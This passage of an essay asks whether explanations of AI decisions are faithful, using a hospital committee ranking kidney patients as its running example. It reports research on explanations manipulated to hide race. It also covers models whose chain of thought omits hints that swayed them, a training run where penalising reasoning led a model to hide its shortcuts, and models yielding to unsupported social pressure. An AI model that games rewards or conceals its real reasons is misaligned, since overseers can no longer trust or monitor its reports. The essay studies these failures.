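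The theorem is about the worst case, and explanations might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then tested whether explanations could predict if the output was sensitive to a feature and which way the feature would move it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and other simple local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

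Their alternative is to run the model many times with altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. That many runs is practical for a program that scores a patient in a fraction of a second, but the committee must first decide what it wants to find out.

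### Manipulated and conflicting explanations

A developer can also hide a factor on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided only by race or gender, using data on reoffending, violent crime and loans. They then modified the classifiers to hide this from the explanations while keeping most decisions on real cases the same. In the two datasets where race was the hidden factor, the simplest version of the attack made LIME rank an irrelevant feature first for every test case. SHAP was harder to fool, but it still failed to rank race or gender first in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the experiment. The attack works because both methods probe a model with artificial cases, which tend to look different from real ones. A hospital that buys its kidney program from a company with an interest in getting it approved therefore cannot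 treat such an explanation as proof that the program has no hidden factors.

Even honest developers can get conflicting explanations of the same prediction from different methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on data from COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a model that classified news text, although LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of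 the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to settle the conflict.

Two explanations can conflict without either being false. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a patient with both factors would lose all 10 of her points if either were removed. A method that measured the effect of removal would therefore assign 10 points to each factor, while SHAP assigns 5 to each. Both results would be accurate because the methods measure different things, and a committee has no basis for choosing between them until it decides which it wants to know.

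One response is to train models so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much the methods disagree. This might spare a hospital some contradictory reports, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. SHAP and the equal-weight version of LIME agree perfectly about the all-or-nothing rule, but neither report distinguishes it from the additive rule.

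### What an evaluator has to know already

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues attribute these failures to a shared problem rather than to particular algorithms. They argue that explanations of single decisions are "too limited a tool to reliably analyze arbitrarily complex decision functions".

They define this precisely using two lists of programs. The first contains every program the hospital might have that would give the woman her actual score. The second leaves out the programs for which SHAP would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the second list allows fewer patterns of scores than the first for some random sample of other patients.

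For decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, whether SHAP is informative depends on what the committee knows about the tree's depth. If the tree could be any depth, SHAP is uninformative, because the explanation doesn't let the committee rule out any scores the program might give a random group of other patients. If the committee knows that the tree has at most six layers of questions, for example, SHAP becomes informative. Günther and colleagues prove comparable results for other methods and show that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

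One of their results applies to methods that explain a decision with a rule such as "patients over 55 with more than three missed appointments go in the bottom half". The rule is informative if it has no exceptions, however deep the decision tree is, but uninformative if it holds for 95% of those patients and the tree can have any depth.

Similarly, in the two-rule example, the committee learns so little from "5 and 5" because it doesn't know beforehand that the program simply adds points for separate factors. If it did, it could work out the whole rule from those numbers. An explanation of a single score may therefore need to come with a guarantee about the whole program from somebody who knows how it was built.

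Günther and colleagues may demand too much of an explanation, since they count only what it rules out. A medical test result can make one disease more likely without excluding any other, and an explanation might likewise make one rule more probable than another. Engineers who have seen many programs trained on transplant records could perhaps use SHAP in this way. However, the committee's members would have to rely on the engineers' experience, because the explanation does not supply it.

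Another approach is to give shares to groups of features instead of to each feature separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that this can succeed, while separate shares can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. A report on the all-or-nothing rule could then read "long wait and high need together: 10", which states the principle correctly. But twenty features form more than a million groups, so somebody has to choose which ones to report.

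These limits matter to patients as well as committees. Günther and colleagues cite work by Freiesleben and colleagues (2026) showing that post-hoc explanations are not enough to contest an algorithmic decision. The consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations under the AI Act to make such challenges possible.

### Finding a forbidden factor

Post-hoc methods have a better record at the more limited task of showing that a model relies on something it should not. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in front of snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its results to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted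 the parts of each picture that had affected the result, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Even the work on manipulation partly supports this use. Before Slack and colleagues disguised their racist classifier, LIME and SHAP both identified race as the deciding factor. Rudin (2018) opposes relying on post-hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, but accepts that one would have exposed a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays. The word showed only which type of machine had taken the picture.

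An explanation can also wrongly suggest that a model uses race. A program that uses only age and criminal record can look as if it uses race because of a correlation, just as a correlation hid a program's use of ethnicity in Peters's example. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS. ProPublica's journalists fitted a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race, which Rudin considers unproven.

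A suspicious explanation is therefore most useful as a reason to test the program. If LIME lists the woman's home address, the committee can rerun the program with a different one. If her ranking changes, the members know that the address affected it, without having to trust LIME. Proxies take more work. LIME might list missed appointments, but someone who knows the neighbourhood has to point out that patients miss them because the clinic is two bus rides away.

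For premise 4, this means the committee may not need a complete account of the program. "Without the missed appointments she would have been twelfth" is a faithful explanation of one part of the ranking, and anyone can understand it. Such an explanation can be enough for the committee to reject the ranking. It is not enough to approve the ranking, because the members would have to think of every other consideration that might have counted wrongly, and a dishonest supplier could have built the program to behave well on altered files.

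### Models simple enough to read

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly, instead of black boxes, for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, nobody knows which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

Her main example is an alternative to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on the Florida data are similar to those of COMPAS. A reader can see at once that it treats young men differently from young women, and can object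 to that without any explanation method.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data come as tables of meaningful features, though people often assume they must be. She reports that in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did. A kidney patient's file is mostly a table of this kind, so a readable model should suit a program that predicts how long a graft will last.

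Readable models have other drawbacks. They take more computing and expert time to build, many organisations have nobody trained to build them, and a company cannot easily charge for three rules that fit on a card. Simplicity can also harm particular patients. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises the proportion of training cases it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a rule is included only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. A kidney program built this way would leave out an exception for a rare disease that affects one patient in 500, however strong the moral reason for it.

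If the program ranks patients rather than only predicting graft survival, its ranking also depends on a view about what is fair. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) investigated whether simple models can capture how people form such views. They interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined helping a hospital design its rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant compared three pairs of patients and explained each choice. The patients could differ in the years of life they would gain, their dependents, obesity, working hours, time on the waiting list and serious crimes.

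Most readable scoring systems are additive, but many participants did not reason additively. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature as more than a simple quantity. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children but not whether she had one or two. Several counted waiting time mainly once it reached five to ten years, which they had heard was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Two counted dependents only if the children or the patient were young, which has the same form as the all-or-nothing rule. Another would put a new patient with a year to live ahead of someone who had waited ten years but had less need, which the all-or-nothing rule forbids.

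The interviewers described five ways of deciding, and many participants said that adding up weighted features was closest to their own. But they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Four participants changed their minds about something during the interview. One first said that working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models do not fit such reasoning. They think lists of rules come closer but might need an unmanageable number of rules, and different ones for each person. They also point out that a model people can read does not necessarily decide as people do.

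The study is small and relies on people's accounts of their own reasoning, which the choice blindness experiments give some reason to doubt. It is also unclear whether a good program has to reason as its users do. The committee could read an additive rule, see that it ignores the age of a patient's children, and either accept that or have the rule changed. With a readable model, the members can at least know what they are disagreeing about, as premise 4 requires.

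But four of the participants said they needed to know more about the patients before deciding. In a hospital, much of that information would be in letters and clinical notes. Babic and colleagues point out that simple models are difficult to build for text, so a program that could use this information would probably be too complex for anyone to read.

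## The reasons language models give for their moral verdicts

A language model could use the letters and clinical notes in the forty patients' files and explain its ranking in ordinary prose. It might write that the 58-year-old woman's graft would probably fail within four years, that most of the others could expect theirs to last at least ten, and that a hospital should give scarce organs to the people who would benefit longest. Every member of the committee could follow this, and some would find it convincing.

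An explanation that convinces people is plausible, but premise 4 requires a faithful one. There is some reason to hope that a language model's explanation can be both, because the model produces text a small piece at a time and each piece depends on everything before it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought, that reasoning can help determine the answer. But the patient's file is still part of the input when the model answers. Her missed appointments could lower her place without leaving any trace in the written reasoning, or they could make the forecast in that reasoning more pessimistic.

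### Two ways to test written reasoning

In the hint test, researchers repeat a question that a model has already answered and add a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. The committee could run this test by adding a line to the woman's file saying that the senior surgeon expects to see her near the bottom.

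*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced a version of this test. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the researchers attributed a suggested answer to an expert, or arranged the correct answers to earlier examples in a pattern. The models' answers shifted to match, but their reasoning gave other grounds and never mentioned the suggestion or the pattern.

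Another approach is to interfere with the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a large model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left, and they also inserted mistakes. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the calculation came to 6%, which was not an option, and the model chose 4.67%.

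In that case the answer clearly depended on the text, but results varied widely across sets of questions. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave no gain in accuracy, and reworded it, which made little difference. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the content of the reasoning, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the phrasing.

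The two tests detect different faults. Suppose the surgeon's remark leads the model to write a more pessimistic forecast for the woman's graft, which puts her thirty-fourth. If the committee edits the forecast, her place changes, so the reasoning passes the second test. But the reasoning omits the surgeon's remark, and only the hint test would reveal that. Conversely, Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful. A surgeon may see immediately that a patient would not survive an operation and then correctly explain why.

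*Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a plain-language account of the Lanham experiments, accepts Turpin's conclusion that the reasoning a model writes does not always reflect how it reached its answer, but states that written reasoning can be quite faithful for some combinations of task and model size.

### How often the reasoning mentions a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to two newer models trained to reason at length before answering. They used six kinds of hints. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length did not indicate completeness. Rewarding the models for correct answers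 raised the rates modestly before they leveled off. When such training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Both models are now old, and Young found that others differ widely. He gave the same kinds of hints to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The worst model's reasoning mentioned the hints that affected its answers in 39.7% of cases, and the best model's did so in 89.9%. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone else's opinion, such as a surgeon's remark.

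The more often a model mentions what influenced its verdict, the more a reader can infer when its reasoning leaves a possible influence out. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that the missed appointments lowered the woman's place, and assumes the model would mention them only if they did. If the model mentions such influences 25% of the time, finding no mention should reduce the committee's estimate to about 43%. If it mentions them 89.9% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 9%. At either rate, a mention would show that the appointments had lowered her place. But the committee would need to know the rate for its own model, and rates measured on exam questions may not hold for patients' files.

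The committee would also need to see the model's reasoning, since many models write a long passage of reasoning followed by a shorter answer for the user, and the answer can omit much of what the reasoning contains. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them the reasoning referred to the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. These figures come from a keyword search, which also counts passages that mention a hint only to dismiss it. Such rates depend on the method used, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

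### Kohlberg's stages and moral language

Nearly all of those questions had known answers. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg to compare the reasons that models and people give when answering moral questions.

Kohlberg sorted moral reasoning into six stages. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that he cannot afford and that might save his dying wife. Someone who says he shouldn't steal it because he would go to prison is reasoning at stage 1. Someone who says he shouldn't because society depends on people obeying the law is at stage 4, and someone who says he should because a right to life outweighs a right to property is at stage 5. The stage depends on the kind of reason, not the verdict, so people at the same stage can disagree about what Heinz should do.

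Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. They asked the model for a direct answer, asked it to reason step by step, or told it to respond as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned a stage of moral development to each of more than 600 responses.

| Stage | Typical reason | Model responses | Typical human share |
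|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Law and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | Rights and social contracts | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 together account for 86% of the models' responses but only about a fifth of people's. Even the smallest model, with about 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. The wording of the request made no statistically significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern of responses "moral ventriloquism". They think the training that makes models' answers acceptable to people also teaches the models the language of mature moral reasoning, without the development that normally leads to it in humans.

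A model's moral language alone does not show that its stated reasons are unfaithful. A model that learned about ethics from books has no obvious need to pass through a stage of fearing punishment, and it could have reached its verdict because of the right to life it cites. Kasat and colleagues did not add hints or edit the models' reasoning, so their results provide little evidence about what caused the answers. They acknowledge that they would need evidence from inside the models to establish their interpretation. They also concede that this interpretation may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to write.

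Some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons from stages 5 and 6 but made choices that Kasat and colleagues associate with stages 3 and 4, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". Across all models, however, reasons and choices were strongly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

Decoupling may not be inconsistency. One of the paper's charts labels breaking a rule as the principled choice and compares the models' choices with the expectation that higher-stage reasoning leads to rule-breaking. But in the dilemma about the doctor, nearly every model followed the rule. If that rule is to tell patients the truth, a model could follow it out of respect for the patient's autonomy, which is as principled a reason as any in the table. Showing a real conflict would require reading each response's reasoning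 about autonomy or life and checking whether the choice contradicts it.

The same chart series shows that the models' choices changed with the dilemma. The models nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, nearly always kept it in the doctor dilemma, and split over the other two. This weakens Kasat and colleagues' argument that the models were not responding to the problems. They inferred this from the finding that each model's stage hardly changed from one dilemma to the next, but a judge who appeals to rights in every case may still be attending to the facts of each one.

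The measurements also have problems. Three model judges gave similar average stages, from 5.35 to 5.47, but they may have disagreed about individual responses, and no human checked the scores. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that irrelevant labels can change model judges' verdicts and explanations even when the texts stay the same. They tested this on summaries, so the finding is a reason for caution rather than direct evidence of an error in the moral scores.

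Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The paper uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to measure how far the models' stages differ from people's. The divergence ranges from about 0.20 to 0.76 across the models in one chart, but is above 0.60 for every model in another. The main table puts 10% of responses in stage 4, but in an appendix only two models have any responses in that stage, at about 11% each, which would make the overall share less than 2%. In all versions of the figures, the models mostly use the language of stages 5 and 6, but it is uncertain how much the models differ from one another.

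### Verdicts that change with the telling

Changing a detail that should not matter gives better evidence about moral reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had a model rewrite each story in several ways and asked four other models who was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and judged that all kept the original conflict.

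Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than chance variation, since the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases when they judged the same story again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language, altered 24.3% of verdicts. Verdicts were least stable when the models had originally blamed nobody.

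A change of narrator could legitimately matter if it made the story more or less believable. But if a model blames a man when he tells the story and excuses him when somebody else tells it, and both times cites only what he did to his sister, neither explanation includes what changed the verdict. For the kidney committee, the equivalent would be a patient who rises in the ranking because her doctor, rather than she herself, wrote the supporting letter.

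The form of the request mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried asking for the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to a separate message, and giving no instructions at all. Structured requests produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, and all three ways of asking agreed in 35.7% of cases. The 35.7% figure may exaggerate the instability, because another model had to turn the free-form advice given without instructions into verdicts. Two human annotators doing the same task agreed on only 66.1% of a sample that included many ambiguous cases.

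Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how nine models respond to social pressure. They asked the models factual and moral questions, then told them, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of the two answers. The favoured answer matched the benchmark's in some cases but not others.

On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers when the pressure was helpful and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers when it was misleading. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8% and abandoned 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan divide each model's correction rate by its abandonment rate and average the results, which gives 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. They conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad.

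That conclusion is too strong for the data. Before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark on 50.3% of the moral questions, about what random guessing between two options would give. GPT-4o scored 48.6%. If a model's own answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, it would be expected to yield to pressure towards the benchmark's answers about as often as to pressure away from them. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026. The experiment does show that many moral answers changed when somebody merely reported an opinion, including answers to which the models had assigned a high probability.

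When models were asked to write out their reasoning first, the rate at which they gave up answers that matched the benchmark rose from 37.1% to 50.7%, and the rate of helpful changes rose by about as much. Kim and Flanigan then classified 500 examples of reasoning in which a model had followed misleading pressure. In about a third of the factual examples, but only 16% of the moral ones, the reasoning reached the right answer and the model gave the other one anyway, which a reader could spot. In 81.6% of the moral examples, the reasoning itself had gone wrong and supported the answer that the pressure favoured, so someone checking only whether the verdict followed from the reasons would have found no problem.

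### Visible reasoning in late 2026

Developers can unintentionally make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing software that passes its tests but does not work.

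Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on one small run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty could affect the model's reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

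A hospital could make the same mistake. If it penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned missed appointments, the model might stop mentioning them but go on ranking patients as before. The problem may be especially likely with moral reasoning, because some reasons are embarrassing to state and people readily reward respectable ones. Kasat and colleagues suspect that something like this has already happened to models' moral language. The Google run shows that it can happen, though that case involved shortcuts rather than moral reasons.

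For now, reading a model's reasoning is useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but warns that this advantage may be lost if training changes or models grow larger. The Google run supports the warning about training, since the misapplied penalty led the model to leave more of its shortcuts out of its reasoning.

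### Whether a moral verdict needs written reasoning

Defenders of written reasoning can reply that it is more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. A model that has to write out a long calculation to get the answer also puts the steps where people can read them. Lanham and colleagues suggest this is one reason the algebra problems gave the most faithful reasoning. Their model got 28% of those problems right without reasoning and 43% with it. On the easiest science questions, where the reasoning made almost no difference to the answers, it scored 96% either way.

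This cannot be the whole explanation. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, but changing the reasoning affected the answers more than on any other set except algebra. A model's answers can therefore depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning does little to make them more accurate. On disputed moral questions, researchers can test whether reasoning changes a model's verdict, but not whether the model needed it to get the verdict right, because measuring accuracy requires agreed answers and, according to premise 2, there are none.

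The available evidence suggests that models can reach many moral verdicts without written reasoning. A model can say in one word who was at fault in a family quarrel, and researchers can sometimes read an answer from a model's internal activity before it has written any reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) compared three small models' answers with and without reasoning. Reasoning greatly improved all three models' results on algebra. On questions about social situations, it raised one model's score only from 65.1% to 65.3%, while the other two gained seven and ten points. The paper also examined the model with the smallest gain more closely, using common-sense questions. When that model strongly favoured an answer at the outset, its reasoning was shorter, contained less argument against the alternatives and more often supported that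 answer. None of these were moral questions, but judging a social situation is closer to moral judgement than algebra is.

Writing out moral reasoning does affect a model's answers, however. Kim and Flanigan's models changed their answers far more often after doing so, though the new answers were no better. Some moral tasks also require many steps. If a hospital's policy adds points for waiting time, subtracts them for certain illnesses and makes exceptions for children and previous donors, a model applying it to forty patients will probably have to write down intermediate results. The committee could then find the line where the model miscounted the woman's years on dialysis.

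The disputed part of the ranking may take up only one line. A model could accurately state the woman's six years of waiting and her four years of expected graft survival, then write that "on balance" the second consideration is more important. That sentence gives the result without showing how the model weighed the two considerations or whether the missed appointments affected the result. A longer passage about fairness would not necessarily show this either.

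The committee can still test the model's explanation by changing the forecast in the written reasoning from four years to fourteen and seeing whether the patient moves up. If she stays thirty-fourth, the forecast probably was not the reason for her place. The members could also ask the model to state, before it ranks anyone, how many years of graft survival should outweigh a year on dialysis, and then check all forty places against that number. If the places fit, the members have a definite rule to argue about, although they still do not know why the model produced it.

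## Finding moral considerations inside a model

The committee can learn whether the ranking depends on a model's written reasoning by editing that text. Researchers who have the model's weights can look inside it to learn what else the ranking depends on. As a language model processes the 58-year-old woman's file, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every word or piece of a word. The model computes its next word from the last of these lists. If her missed appointments lowered her place in the ranking, they must have done so through these numbers, even if the model never mentioned the appointments in its written reasoning.

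### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's hidden state. Researchers might run the model on a thousand files, half of which mention missed appointments, and fit a formula that separates the two halves. If the formula also works on new files, the information is decodable, meaning that it is easy to extract from the hidden state. But much of what a file contains will probably be decodable because the model has just processed it, so decodability does not show that the information affected the model's decision. Similarly, a surgeon who has read the file could recite the woman's address even if it had no effect on the surgeon's judgement.

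To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to interfere with the model. In ablation, they switch off part of the network, or replace its output with an average, and check whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a pattern to the hidden state, such as the average difference between the hidden states for files with and without missed appointments, and check whether patients move down the list. Any large enough disturbance can change an answer, so careful researchers also switch off random parts or add a random pattern of the same size for comparison.

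*Decoded but Unused* (2026) shows that information a probe can detect inside a model can have little effect on the model's answers. It uses 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each told in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. It tests two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model: a base version trained only to predict text, and a version also trained to follow instructions. A probe could tell sympathetic from condemning accounts with 92% accuracy in the base version and about 97% in the instruction-trained one. Yet the sympathetic account made the base version more inclined to answer "Yes" in only 51% of cases, about what chance would give, compared with 83% for the instruction-trained version. In the instruction-trained version, switching off ten attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, removed 59% of the effect,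 while switching off ten random heads removed none of it.

A model that has only learned to predict text may not have been judging the events at all, so it is unsurprising that the framing did not change its answers. Still, anyone who had seen only the 92% figure would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what affected the answers.

### Ethical frameworks in four steps of reasoning

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked for whole ethical frameworks. They had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B work through 1,200 scenarios, 400 from each of three benchmarks. In four steps, the models identified the moral issue, considered intentions and context, looked at the case from several perspectives, and gave a judgement. Another model then divided 100 points for each step among five frameworks.

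| Framework | Its test of a right act | A reason of this kind in the kidney case |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Follows rules everyone could adopt and treats nobody merely as a means | The hospital promised to count waiting time |
| Act utilitarianism | Produces the greatest net benefit | The kidney would last longer in someone else |
| Virtue ethics | Is what a person of good character would do | A compassionate committee would make allowance for the two buses |
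| Contractualism | Fits principles nobody could reasonably reject | She could reject a rule that penalises living far from the clinic |
| Contractarianism | Fits rules that self-interested people would agree on | Anyone who may need a kidney gains if recipients look after theirs |

The framework with the most points changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of consecutive steps, depending on the model, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept the same one throughout. The reasoning is less erratic than these figures suggest, because the leading framework typically had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a change can be a small shift in emphasis. People also consider duties and then consequences without being confused. In a separate test on six OpenAI models, answers matched the benchmarks 60.8% of the time when the models reasoned in steps and could mix frameworks, and 53.4% when they had to keep to one. But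 mixing frameworks may make models easier to talk out of their answers. When Huang and colleagues tried to argue models out of 40 answers, they succeeded in 88.3% of attempts on answers that had switched frameworks and 68.3% on those that had kept to one.

They then trained probes on Llama and Qwen, whose weights are public, to predict how the points for each step were divided. The probes did best at the 63rd of 81 layers in Llama and the 17th of 81 in Qwen. Their error there was 22.2% lower in Llama and 16.8% lower in Qwen than that of a baseline that made a prediction for each step without using the hidden state. Probes at 26 of Llama's layers and 14 of Qwen's did almost equally well, so neither of the best layers is a special site for ethics.

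For the steering experiment, Huang and colleagues calculated the average difference between hidden states from answers that kept one framework and from answers that switched, then added it to the models' hidden states as they wrote. Without steering, consistent answers were more accurate than inconsistent ones by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. With steering, the gap grew to 4.0 points in Qwen, but in Llama consistent answers became less accurate than inconsistent ones by 0.2 points. The researchers had compressed the steered models to save memory but not the unsteered ones, so compression may account for some of the change. They say that two models are too few to tell which effect is typical.

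None of this shows why a model reached a verdict. The probes read the hidden state at the end of each step, after the model had written that step. A model that has just written a sentence about duty very likely represents duty somewhere in its hidden state, so the probes may have recovered little more than the topic of the text. The steering pushed models towards consistency in general, not towards or away from any one framework. To show that a model ranked the woman thirty-fourth because of the consequences, researchers would have to suppress its representation of consequences and find that her rank changed.

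Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, in *Where Paths Split*, come closer to that. They find points inside the network where pathways linked to different frameworks divide. They then block all but one pathway, which makes the model reason more in the framework they chose. This gives a developer some control over the reasoning, but the committee could not use it to learn which framework had affected a ranking made with every pathway open.

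### Answers settled in advance

Probes are more informative about when a model settles on an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained a probe to predict each model's final answer from its hidden state just before it began to reason, and scored the probe from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The probe scored above 0.99 for every model on whether a piece of social behaviour was acceptable, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic problems, where reasoning generally helped the models most.

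The models answered between 81% and 89% of the social questions correctly. A probe that detected only the correct answer could not have scored 0.99, so the probe must also have predicted the models' mistakes.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the opposite answer. Steering changed answers more often than a random pattern of the same size did, and the written reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. One steered model, asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, wrote that Messi was a basketball player. That invented premise is easy to spot, but an invented forecast about a kidney would be harder to catch. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them, which a careful reader could notice.

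An early answer is not always final. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. Difficult moral questions may also differ from easy social ones. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that the internal patterns for dilemmas mostly encode the particular conflict, and concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment".

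Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to detect motivated reasoning, in which a model changes its answer to match a hint and then argues for the new answer as if the hint had not been there. They ran the hint test on three models and kept only cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The task was to distinguish answers changed by the hint from answers the model would have given anyway. A probe applied before the model wrote anything did about as well as a second model, GPT-5 nano, that read all of the reasoning, and a probe applied at the end did better.

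In one of the models, probes could decode the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, hardly better than chance in the middle, and with 95% accuracy near the end. The hint seems to become relevant again just before the model answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the behaviour.

To train a probe that detects the influence of a senior surgeon's remark, researchers need many cases in which they already know whether the remark changed the ranking. They find out by running each file again without it. The committee could do the same with the woman's file and see directly whether the remark changed the ranking. A probe would save time on thousands of files, but researchers could train one only after somebody suspected that the remark had an influence.

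### Neurons that respond to moral content

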